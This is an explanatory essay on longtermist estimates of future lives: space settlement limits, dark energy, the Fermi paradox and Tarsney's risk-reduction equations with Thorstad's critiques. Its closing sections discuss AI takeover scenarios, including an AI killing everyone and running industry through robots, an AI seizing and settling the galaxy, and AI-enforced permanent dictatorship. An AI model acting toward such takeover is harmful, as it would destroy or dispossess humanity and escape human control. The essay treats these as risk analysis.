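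About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those that people can observe in principle. The rest are observable because their light set out long ago, when they were closer. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already too far away to reach from Earth.

Slower travel shrinks the reachable region quickly, because volume depends on the cube of distance. At a steady 0.1c, settlers could reach about 20 million galaxies, a thousandth as many as at light speed. A probe that coasts doesn't get as far as one that keeps up its speed. The 0.8c probes in the table travel about 7.6 billion light years before the expansion of the universe effectively stops them. Probes that stopped often to refuel and return to 0.8c could travel 13.2 billion light years and reach five times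 as many galaxies. They would also need to survive only millions of years between stops.

The reachable region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies in the Milky Way's group would still be reachable. A ten-million-year delay would lose about 0.2%, less than the 1% in Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by just one part in five billion.

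### If dark energy is weakening

These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, never changes in density. Since 2024 several surveys have suggested that it does. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, w is always −1. Expansion can keep accelerating only if w stays below −1/3.

The strongest evidence for a change comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping tens of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. *Gravitational-Susceptibility Dip Behind DESI's results* (2026) reports that DESI's second set of data, combined with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang, differs from the constant model by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernova data makes the difference 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue. Chance would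 produce a difference of at least 3 standard deviations about once in 370 tries.

Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026, *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*) added six years of data from another survey and found a preference of 3.0 standard deviations for dark energy that changes. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae, also favours changing dark energy. But Efstathiou (2026, *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*) found a preference of only 1.6 when he combined the same catalogue with DESI's distances and left out the Big Bang's afterglow. He argues that small measurement errors could explain the rest. However, Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026, *Dark energy could be fading*) that she was "very convinced" by DESI's result.

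If dark energy does fade, the stakes could rise or fall. If the best-fitting formula from Abbott and colleagues continued to hold, the universe's expansion would stop accelerating in roughly nine billion years. This is only an illustration, because the formula is a convenient summary of the past. In the model in *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), the acceleration ends and settlers could keep reaching new galaxies indefinitely. Ord doubts that they would gain unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before they arrive and they would eventually meet other civilisations.

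Fading could also lead the universe to collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) describes a model in which the universe ends 33.3 billion years after the Big Bang, or about 19.5 billion years from now. That would cut the 10^13 years that Newberry allows for the Milky Way by a factor of about 500, and reduce the total number of digital lives there from 10^45 to 2 × 10^42. Newberry's Solar System totals would not change, since they cover only 2.5 billion years.

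### Why nobody is here

If settling galaxies is feasible, other civilizations have had plenty of time to do it. Many Earth-like planets are billions of years older than Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at 0.5c could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 0.99c, probes that set out five billion years ago could have reached it from 388 million galaxies. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. One natural answer to this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is that settlement is much harder than it looks.

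*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that we see no alien civilisations because exponential growth exhausts a civilisation's resources. Such a limit might well rule out rapid expansion, but even slow probes could fill the galaxy in far less time than it has existed.

We may have detected no other civilisations because they don't last long. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that lifetimes of roughly 5,000 to 100,000 years would be consistent with this lack of detections even if every Earth-like planet produced intelligent life. But self-replicating probes could outlive the civilisations that sent them, so this explanation requires that civilisations usually die out before launching any. Hostile AI is an unlikely cause, because it would probably expand into space too.

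Other civilisations may be able to expand but choose not to, or may be hiding. Armstrong and Sandberg object that every group within every civilisation would have to make that choice, since a single group with a star's worth of energy could launch the probes. Hiding is more plausible if one early civilisation got everywhere first and stopped anyone else from expanding visibly.

The simplest reply is that civilisations are extremely rare. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, the engineer Eric Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes largely from multiplying best guesses. In their example, a civilisation arises at a star only if nine things happen, each with a probability of 0.1. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an average of 100 civilisations and almost no chance of being empty. If each probability is instead unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0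 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because several of the probabilities may be small at once.

Real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how often life begins. Using ranges based on the scientific literature, and accounting for the fact that we have found no signs of other civilizations, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at 39% to 85%. The lack of signs should therefore not be surprising, whether or not settlement is feasible.

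### How far the silence should lower the credence

A small calculation shows how much depends on rarity. Let N be the average number of civilisations that would have reached Earth by now if settlement were feasible. If they arise independently, the chance that none has come is e^−N. If settlement is infeasible, that chance is 1. Someone who starts with a credence p that settlement is feasible should, by Bayes' rule, move to

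p × e^−N ÷ (p × e^−N + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and N = 1, this is 0.184 ÷ 0.684, or 27%. The last two rows of the table are for people who are unsure of N and consider every order of magnitude in a range equally likely.

| Assumed N | Chance of silence if settlement is feasible | New credence, starting from 50% | New credence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 89% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 77% |
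| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Between 10^−2 and 10^8 | 18% | 15% | 61% |
| Between 10^−20 and 10^10 | 66% | 40% | 86% |

The silence is very strong evidence only for someone who is confident that civilisations are common. The assumptions in the bottom row seem closest to what biologists know, and they lower a credence of 50% only to 40%. Even the drop to 0.005% would lower an estimate of expected lives by only a factor of 10,000.

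The silence is also stronger evidence against travel between galaxies than against travel between stars. Suppose that, by two billion years ago, one galaxy in a thousand had produced a civilisation willing to expand. If probes could cross between galaxies at 0.5c, the expected number of civilisations reaching the Milky Way (N) would be about 2,600, so the silence would practically rule out such travel. If probes could travel only within their own galaxy, N would be 0.001, and the silence would be almost no evidence against travel between stars.

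If settlement is feasible and the sky is still empty, the most likely reason is that few other civilizations exist, which would leave far more for humanity's descendants. Armstrong and Sandberg make this point. The empty sky therefore lowers the chance of a large future but raises its probable size if it happens.

### Civilisations that are not yet visible

Expanding civilisations could be common enough to matter without our seeing any, because fast ones arrive soon after their light does. The warning time in years is roughly the distance in light years × (c ÷ speed − 1), ignoring cosmic expansion. A civilisation that starts a billion light years away is visible for a billion years before it arrives if it spreads at 0.5c, but for only about ten million years if it spreads at 0.99c.

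The physicist S. Jay Olson has worked out much of the theory of such expansion, including what it would look like from Earth. Ord explains that a growing sphere of settled galaxies would appear egg-shaped, with the pointed end towards the observer, because light from the near side arrives sooner. Astronomers could search galaxy surveys for egg-shaped regions where the galaxies look unusually dim or have odd colours. But a civilisation could avoid detection by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone outside its territory.

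In a 2021 paper, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues argue that there are probably "loud" alien civilisations, which expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Life like ours seems to require several unlikely steps, so most of it should appear late, on planets that stay habitable for a very long time. Yet humans have appeared surprisingly early. Hanson's team argues that this is because new civilisations can only arise before loud ones fill the space. They estimate that loud civilisations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and could meet humanity's descendants in 200 million to two billion years. The argument is much weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable, because humans may then not be early.

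This model also raises a problem for the calculation above. If settlers prevent new species from evolving, every species like ours will find its own planet unoccupied, no matter how much of the universe is settled. The absence of visitors on Earth would then be weaker evidence that settlement is infeasible. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker, because they disagree about what anyone can infer from their own existence. The absence of large altered regions in the sky would still be evidence, mainly against slow and conspicuous expansion.

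### Sharing the universe

Neighbouring civilisations would greatly reduce the number of galaxies that humanity could lose. Hanson's team estimates that each loud civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which is between 1/200,000 and 1/700 of the 20 billion within Ord's limit. But at Newberry's 10^45 digital lives per galaxy, even 100,000 galaxies would hold 10^50 lives, far more than the Milky Way alone.

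Competition also increases the loss from delay. If neighbours were expanding at nearly the speed of light, starting a year late would move the eventual border about half a light year closer to home. For a territory of a million galaxies, roughly 640 million light years in radius, the loss would be about one part in 400 million. That is about ten times Ord's figure for an empty universe, but even a million-year delay would lose only about 0.2% of the territory.

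Other civilisations could also reduce the value lost if humanity went extinct, since they might settle the galaxies that humanity's descendants would have settled. Suppose that they would eventually settle 90% of those galaxies, and that each would have half the value it would have had if humanity's descendants had settled it. Human extinction would then lose 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the value of those galaxies. If an AI replaced humanity and expanded in its place, other civilisations would get far fewer of those galaxies, and the loss would depend mainly on what the AI did with the ones it settled.

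## A model of risk reduction with and without settlement

Newberry assumes in these totals that if humanity survives its present dangers, its civilisation will last for its full possible lifespan. But a later catastrophe could end it, and settlers need time to reach other stars. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, accounts for both in an equation for the value of reducing extinction risk. A second equation gives the value without settlement. Dividing the first result by the second gives the factor by which settlement increases the value, which ranges from barely above one to billions, depending on how dangerous the later future is.

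### Two ways to spend $1 million

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to give. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2021 that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the money would save about 333 lives. At 30 healthy years per life, that is about 10,000 healthy life-years, which Tarsney uses as the unit of value. The philanthropist could instead spend the money on lowering extinction risk, for example through research on new pathogens. This would be the better choice if its expected value were more than one unit.

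For the second option, only benefits more than a thousand years away count. To estimate how much the money raises humanity's chance of surviving that long, Tarsney supposes that everyone on Earth, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise it by one percentage point. Five billion workers would put in 10^16 hours. The $1 million pays for 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10^-12 of the total, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-12 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-14. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because early work on a neglected problem probably achieves more than later work. Another estimate that Tarsney cites implies 10^-7, which is five million times higher.

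The benefit lasts only until a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Such an event can be negative, destroying the civilisation that the money helped to save, or positive, creating a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, such as when another species on Earth evolves intelligence or aliens arrive.

### The equation with settlement

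In the cubic growth model, people settle other stars in every direction, and the expected value of the gift is

value = p × ∫ (vE + vS × n(s × (t − t0))) × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T.

- p is the increase in the chance of survival, 2 × 10^-14.
- t is the time in years, counted from a thousand years after today. T is 10^14 years, when the last stars burn out.
- vE is the value that people on Earth produce each year. Tarsney uses 6 billion healthy life-years, or 600,000 units.
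- vS is the yearly value from each settled star. An average of 300 million people per star gives 30,000 units.
- s is the speed at which settlement spreads, 0.1c, and t0 is the date at which it starts, which Tarsney sets to zero.
- n(x) is the number of stars within x light years of Earth. Out to 130,000 light years, far enough to include the whole Milky Way, it is (4/3)πx³ × 2.2 × 10^-5. Beyond that, each cubic light year adds only 2.9 × 10^-10 stars.
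- r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, and e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t.

The settled region is a sphere whose radius grows at a constant rate, so the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time. The exponential factor reduces the value of later years and eventually shrinks faster than the cube grows.

If the first nullifying event usually comes before settlers have filled the Milky Way, the integral has a simple answer. Since ∫ t³e^(−rt) dt from zero to infinity is 6/r⁴,

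value ≈ 2 × 10^-14 × (600,000/r + 0.0166/r⁴).

The first term in the brackets is Earth's contribution and the second is the stars'. The total equals one unit when r is about 0.000135 a year, so risk reduction beats vitamin A if the real rate is lower than that. A rate of 0.000135 means one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average, or a 1.3% chance in any century.

Nobody knows the real rate. Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 0.01 a year but sees no clear reason to rule out 10^-20 or less.

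### The equation without settlement

The steady state model leaves out the stars:

value = p × vE × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T.

T is now 500 million years, roughly the earliest the brightening Sun could make Earth uninhabitable. Even if no nullifying event ever happened, the gift would be worth only 2 × 10^-14 × 600,000 × 5 × 10^8 = 6 units. It beats vitamin A only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this condition extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed that rate.

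| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for the first | Value with settlement (units) | Value without (units) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 | about 1 |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 | 29 |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 | 28,000 |
| 10^-5 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 | 28 million |
| 10^-6 | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 | 4 billion |
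| 10^-8 | 100 million years | 4.5 × 10^11 | 1.2 | 380 billion |

For the first four rows, the ratio is 1 + 2.8 × 10^-8/r³. Settlement hardly matters when later risk is high, because the civilisation usually ends before its ships have gone far. At a rate of 10^-2, the first nullifying event comes after a century on average, when settlers have travelled ten light years. At 10^-4, it comes after 10,000 years on average, when they have travelled a thousand light years and the sphere they occupy has a million times the volume.

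Tarsney acknowledges that the equation undercounts nearby stars. The Sun's neighbourhood has about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, nearly 200 times the average Tarsney uses. With that density, the ratio in the top row would be about 6, which is still small. The equation also overestimates population, because it assumes each star has its full population as soon as the first ship arrives.

The stars contribute as much as Earth when r is about 0.003 a year, which corresponds to a 26% risk per century. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level forever, settlement would multiply the value of the gift by between five and six. Vitamin A would still do about 27,000 times as much good as the gift, so the feasibility of starships would make little difference to the choice between them.

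### Other speeds, populations and gifts

The next table shows how the threshold changes with some of the inputs. Risk reduction beats vitamin A when the real rate is below the figure in the middle column.

| Assumptions | Threshold for r, per year | Equivalent risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement at 0.1c | 0.000135 | 1.3% |
| Settlement at 0.1c, starting 10,000 years later | 0.000104 | 1.0% |
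| Settlement at 0.01c | 0.000024 | 0.24% |
| Settlement at 0.1c, with 10^25 digital minds per star | about 1 | near certainty |
| No settlement | 0.000000012 | 0.00012% |
| No settlement, less cautious inputs | 0.006 | 45% |

A tenfold lower speed means a thousand times fewer stars at any given date. The threshold falls by a factor of only 5.6, the fourth root of a thousand, because a slightly safer civilisation has much longer to spread. But if the rate is fixed, a slow civilisation loses 99.9% of the value from the stars. Starting late matters less than moving slowly. Even if starships took another ten thousand years to develop, the threshold would fall by less than a quarter.

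The digital row uses Bostrom's figure for the number of minds that one star could power, which raises the yearly value per star to 10^20 units. The threshold of one event a year is not meaningful in itself, because at that rate nearly all the value would come in the first few years, when the ships would have travelled less than half a light year and the equation would include only a few millionths of a star. A more careful calculation that includes only Proxima Centauri, which ships at 0.1c would reach after 42 years, gives a threshold of about 0.37 a year.

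Anyone who could build a swarm around Proxima Centauri could build one around the Sun first. Tarsney's no-settlement equation leaves this out because it keeps the population near its present size. Adding the 3 × 10^13 people whom the asteroid belt's nitrogen could support in large cylinders would raise the threshold to 0.00006, almost half the threshold with interstellar settlement. With 2.4 × 10^15 people, the limit set by shielding, it would be about 0.005. If the added population were digital minds, 5 × 10^14 would be enough for risk reduction to beat vitamin A at a rate of 10^-3. That is less than a millionth of the number that satellites made from half of Mercury could run. These calculations assume that the populations will exist within a thousand years, which is optimistic for the cylinders. But they suggest that the choice between the two gifts depends more on whether anyone builds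 on a large scale around the Sun than on whether anyone settles other stars.

In the last row of the table, which comes from Tarsney, $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion instead of 2 × 10^-14, and the Solar System eventually produces 100 times as much value as it does today. Adding interstellar settlement to those inputs raises the threshold only from 0.006 to 0.00601. People who think work on extinction risk is fairly effective can therefore justify it without assuming interstellar settlement.

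### Slow settlement and falling birth rates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Tarsney's settlers spread unrealistically fast. People who reach a new planet have plenty of land and resources, so they have little reason to leave until it becomes crowded. If a settlement takes 1,000 years to mature and the next star is five light years away, as Thorstad supposes, the frontier moves at 0.005c and the threshold falls to 0.0000145 a year, or 0.145% a century.

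Tarsney's equation confirms this. The speed is 20 times lower, so there are 20³ = 8,000 times fewer stars, and the fourth root of 8,000 is about 9.5. Thorstad adds that at the old threshold, where the two gifts were equally valuable, vitamin A would now be 500 times as valuable as risk reduction. This understates his case, because the equation gives more than 4,000 times.

However, the correction depends on short jumps. If ships travelled 100 light years at 0.1c and each settlement took 1,000 years to mature, the frontier would move at 0.05c and the threshold would be about 0.00008. Self-replicating machines would also move on before a planet became crowded. Thorstad accepts something close to this, since he thinks digital populations programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to fill the available space.

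His more basic objection is that the number of people a place could support is a poor forecast of how many will live there. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now, and in most rich countries the figure has been too low to replace the population for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. At 1.8 births per woman, the total would be about 30 billion.

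Suppose the gift could save all 30 billion of those lives, at 70 healthy years each. It would be worth about 0.000004 units with Tarsney's cautious estimate of its effect on risk, and about 21 units with the estimate of 10^-7. So even if the population declined permanently, choosing between the two gifts would require a better estimate of how much risk the money removes. Thorstad points out that if the future population will be so small, increasing it may do far more good than protecting it.

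One argument that birth rates could recover is that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the process would take centuries. He also doesn't expect technology to help much, since birth rates fell while washing machines and shorter working hours arrived. Answering Mathers (2025) in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks selection will eventually raise fertility unless someone actively prevents it. He also notes that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them.

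Ord replied differently in comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He regards carrying capacity as a rough guide, but a better one than extending current trends for millions of years. He thinks adding scenarios of permanent decline would help but wouldn't change the expected value much. That seems right, since even a 90% chance of permanent decline would cut the expected number of lives only tenfold.

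### Whether later risk stays high

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that if existential risk stays high, the future saved by reducing it now will probably be short. This weakens the common argument that reducing the risk is urgent because it is high. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad recalculates Newberry's totals to account for continuing risk. With a constant 20% risk per century, the estimated number of biological lives in the Milky Way falls from 10^36 to 4 × 10^25. With a 0.1% risk, it falls to 10^28.

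Those reduced totals are still far too high because they ignore travel time and assume that people fill the whole galaxy from the first century. With settlement at 0.1c and Newberry's 10^14 people per star, Tarsney's equation gives about 2 × 10^16 lives at a 20% risk per century, and about 6 × 10^25 at 0.1%. If the risk stays at 20%, biological settlement of the galaxy would fall far short of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24, even if settlement is certain to begin.

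Anyone who believes both that present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value has to expect the risk to fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. Thorstad doubts that it will, because each generation would have to make sacrifices mostly for the benefit of later ones, with no way to make them do the same.

Ord agrees that keeping the risk low is difficult and essential. But he points out that the family of animals that includes the nautilus has lasted for 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur. The gift doesn't have to cause such a low rate, as long as there is some chance that humanity reaches it anyway.

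Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds that a constant yearly risk is often the wrong model. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity a less than one in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Rendall finds that much too pessimistic. A nuclear war could happen in any year, but a species develops superintelligent AI only once, and if it survives, that danger may not return. He puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. He called this a subjective judgement when a commenter asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%.

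Even if the rate is constant, uncertainty about it has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 a year are equally likely. If civilisation then survives for a thousand years, the lower rate becomes about 20,000 times as likely as the higher one, and the best estimate of the rate falls from about 0.005 to 0.0001 a year.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that these doubts lower the value of preventing a catastrophe by only a few orders of magnitude. If there is a 10% chance that risk can fall to almost zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, that value falls a hundredfold. A commenter replied that the argument originally required only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also requires a technology powerful enough to remove every other risk, which many people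 don't believe is coming.

Settlement might itself lower the risk, which would make it far more valuable than the ratios in the first table suggest. If it reduced the rate from 10^-3 to 10^-5, the gift would be worth almost three billion times as much as without settlement, compared with 29 times if the rate stayed at 10^-3. Another commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post expects the chance of total destruction to become negligible once people live around several stars. But a commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that more colonies mean more places where someone might build a weapon or an AI that could destroy them all. Ships moving at 0.1c couldn't outrun an AI that spread at 0.5c.

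### Why doubt about feasibility changes so little

Using a single best guess for each input leaves out most of the expected value, so Tarsney asks how little credence a reasonable person could give to the favourable possibilities. He suggests at least one in 1,000 for interstellar settlement and, if it happens, at least one in 1,000 for a rate of 10^-6 or lower. Most of the remaining credence goes to an Earthbound future with a rate of 10^-3, in which the gift is worth about 0.00001 units. The gift's expected value is still 47 units, because 47 million × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is 47.

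For someone who keeps the same credence in a low rate and starts with a 50% credence in settlement, the gift is worth about 24,000 units. If learning about closed ecosystems, fuel and braking lowers that credence to 5%, the gift is still worth 2,400. The credence would have to fall below about one in 47,000 for vitamin A to be worth more. Nothing known about starships or self-replicating probes supports that much confidence that they will fail.

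Doubt about the rate is even less effective, because the value is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the rate while settlers are still in the Milky Way. A rate ten times lower makes the gift worth 10,000 times as much, so a 1% credence in the lower rate adds 100 times as much expected value as certainty about the higher rate would.

Tarsney suggests a credence of at least one in a million that settled stars support 10^25 digital minds each. Combined with the other two minimum credences, this raises the value of the gift further, to 1.6 × 10^11 units. A one in 100 chance of travelling at 0.8c or faster then adds very little.

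An anonymous reviewer of the paper thought such minimums could be far too high. The reviewer might give the digital scenario and speeds of 0.8c a probability as low as 10^-1000, which would make their contribution effectively zero. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, since both seem technologically feasible and a future civilisation would have understandable reasons to want them. But he concedes that the judgement is partly subjective and invites readers to try their own figures.

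A probability of 10^-1000 is about the chance that 3,300 fair coins all land heads. That might be reasonable for something that contradicted well-tested physics in many independent ways, but a swarm of solar-powered computers doesn't contradict any well-tested physics. Even a strong argument that digital minds are impossible would have a vastly greater chance than 10^-1000 of containing a mistake. Accepting the reviewer's figure also wouldn't remove the 47 units, which don't require digital minds or speeds above 0.1c.

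### Acting on tiny probabilities

Those 47 units come almost entirely from a one in a million credence that the favourable future is possible. Even if it is, the gift has only a 2 × 10^-14 chance of affecting whether it happens. The $1 million therefore has about a 2 × 10^-20 chance of doing the good that justifies it, or about 2 × 10^-26 for the larger total with digital minds. A donor has to decide whether a chance that small is worth giving up 333 nearly certain lives.

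Someone who maximises expected value would give up any certain good for a chance at a large enough prize, however unlikely the prize is. Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism. Ord suggests that Thorstad's arguments work better as a challenge to maximising expected value than as a correction to the estimates.

Tarsney proposes a rough test in which one lists the possible results of each gift from worst to best, cuts off the same small probability at both ends, and recalculates. The more probability one has to remove before the decision changes, the less the decision depends on extremes. With cautious inputs, removing 10^-18 or less might be enough to make vitamin A the better choice. For someone who thinks the other gift lowers extinction risk by 10^-7, and that settlement, digital populations and a very low rate are each more likely than not, one might have to remove 10^-8 or more.

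The probability is tiny partly because the gift is small. Tarsney's 2 × 10^-14 is one donor's share of an effort that would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. A government deciding whether to fund much of that effort would not face a tiny probability of success, just as an election matters even though a single vote almost never decides it. This reply doesn't address the one in a million credence, because spending more doesn't change it. People who share Rendall's 5% or 10% credence in lasting safety, and who think settlement is reasonably likely, don't have that problem. The worry about fanaticism applies mainly to people who think a large future is almost impossible but still let it decide their choices.

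Tarsney's minimum for the digital scenario holds only if the other possible values per star average zero or more. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million credence to stars full of happy digital minds should presumably also consider stars full of miserable ones. If the two were equally likely and equally extreme, they would cancel out. Evidence about rockets or chips can't show which is more likely.

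Infinite values cause a worse problem. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. A commenter objected that every other action also has some chance of an infinite result, so all actions would have infinite expected value, which could not be used to rank them.

Another commenter noted that in ordinary life, bigger promises are usually less likely to come true, often by enough to reduce their expected value. If the same were true of the future, a total of 10^45 lives might be worth no more in expectation than 10^14. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nobody can be certain that probabilities fall this fast, and that even a small credence that they don't is enough to restore the large expected values. The reply is valid, but it uses the same reasoning that the critics reject.

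In earlier work, Tarsney developed a rule that sometimes lets people ignore small probabilities. It forbids choosing an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. The total includes value the donor can't affect. When this background value is very uncertain, a small chance of an enormous gain can improve the odds of reaching every level, so the rule requires even someone who dislikes betting on unlikely gains to take it. Tarsney thinks the background value is probably uncertain enough for the rule to favour reducing extinction risk over a health programme, but he calls such cases borderline because other reasonable estimates of the probabilities could reverse the result.

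## What the limits change for different AI outcomes

Tarsney's equations compare a future in which humanity survives with one in which it doesn't. But an AI catastrophe could also leave an AI or a dictator in control, for example, and either might use machines to settle the galaxy. In these cases, how much the limits on space settlement matter depends on whether they apply to machines or only to living people.

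### Limits on people and limits on machines

The table sorts the main limits by cause, and its last column gives their effect on Newberry's six totals of future lives. None of the limits listed rules out the two Earth totals, 10^14 lives and 10^18 with digital minds.

| Limit | Cause | Who it affects | Could advanced AI remove it? | Effect on future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and childbirth in weak gravity | Biology | People | Probably, by building rotating habitats | Removes no total, but could keep families off Mars and the Moon |
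| Shielding, nitrogen and other habitat material | Biology and engineering | People | Mostly, by mining comets or planets | Cuts the Solar System's 10^27 to about 10^23 if people use only asteroids |
| Getting people to another star alive and raising children there | Biology and engineering | People | Perhaps | Could remove the Milky Way's 10^36 |
| A complete industry in space | Engineering | Both | Probably | Could remove all four space totals |
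| A self-copying factory small enough to launch | Engineering | Both | Probably | Could remove the Milky Way's 10^36 and 10^45 |
| Fuel, braking and dust | Physical law and engineering | Both | Partly, but not the minimum energy | Could remove the Milky Way's 10^36 and 10^45 |
| Waste heat and the energy cost of computing | Physical law | Mainly machines | No, though better designs would help | Removes no total, but slows construction and caps digital populations |
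| Speed of light and cosmic expansion | Physical law | Both | No | Removes no total, but puts most galaxies out of reach |

No physical law by itself rules out any of the estimated totals. The limits that could rule one out all involve engineering or biology, and better technology might ease them. The answers about AI are judgements, since nobody has yet built most of what they describe.

The next table shows the largest of Newberry's totals that remains under different assumptions, and how far an AI could expand. It leaves out other galaxies and counts only conscious lives.

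| Assumption | Largest number of future lives | Region an AI could control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing prevents settlement | 10^45 | Milky Way |
| People can't live beyond Earth | 10^45 | Milky Way |
| Nothing can settle another star | 10^30 | Solar System |
| Digital minds aren't conscious | 10^36 | Milky Way |
| Digital minds aren't conscious, and people can't live beyond Earth | 10^14 | Milky Way |
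| Digital minds aren't conscious, and nothing can settle another star | 10^27 | Solar System |

Limits on human bodies do not shrink the region an AI could control. A limit that stopped all interstellar travel would confine the AI to one star out of about 10^11 and cut the largest total by a factor of 10^15.

### Extinction with no successor

People could use AI to cause extinction without any AI taking over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives engineered diseases and drones as examples, and estimates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar. An AI might also kill everyone and then stop working because nobody was left to run its power stations.

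In these cases nothing from Earth settles space, so the loss is the full total in the table. If nothing could have reached another star anyway, the loss is at most 10^30 lives instead of 10^45. Evidence that people can't live in space greatly changes the estimated loss only if digital minds don't count.

An AI that killed everyone would survive only if machines could maintain industry without people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because those jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning. Robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

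If Binder is right, AI may be able to run factories soon after it can outwit everyone. Extinction with no successor would then be more likely to come from people misusing AI or from an AI that acted too early than from a patient AI with long-term goals.

### Takeover by an AI that expands

An AI that takes over wouldn't need air, gravity or children, so it could use the asteroids, the Sun and perhaps the rest of the galaxy even if humans could never leave Earth. Settling Mars first probably wouldn't prevent this, since Ord expects such an AI to reach the settlements too.

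Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI that wanted to do research, build enormous temples or make paperclips would benefit from a large workforce. The workers might be AIs whose lives matter morally. If so, a takeover wouldn't necessarily destroy the value of the future, though it could make the future much worse.

If the same number of lives would exist with or without an AI takeover, the loss from the takeover is that number multiplied by the difference in the average value of a life. Suppose good lives have a value of 1 and lives under the AI average 0.4. A Solar System with 10^30 lives then loses the equivalent of 6 × 10^29 good ones, and a Milky Way with 10^45 loses 6 × 10^44. Limits on travel change the number of lives but provide no evidence about how good those lives would be.

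*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against sorting futures into nearly worthless and nearly perfect ones, partly because different groups may share the available resources. For example, an AI might take the other stars and leave humanity the Sun. Humanity would then keep only 10^30 of the galaxy's possible 10^45 digital lives, but that is still a million times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. If living people could never have reached the other stars, the AI would not be taking anywhere they could have lived.

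### Permanent rule by a few people

Dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials who may turn against them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could remove this check. Machines that obey the dictator could run the army and the government, and AI surveillance could find dissenters. The dictator could also copy the regime's values into AI systems, which would preserve them more reliably than a constitution or scripture. If the dictator left power to an AI successor, human lifespans wouldn't limit how long the regime lasted.

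Binder adds that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers with oil revenue can already ignore the public, and he writes that full automation could put every state in the same position.

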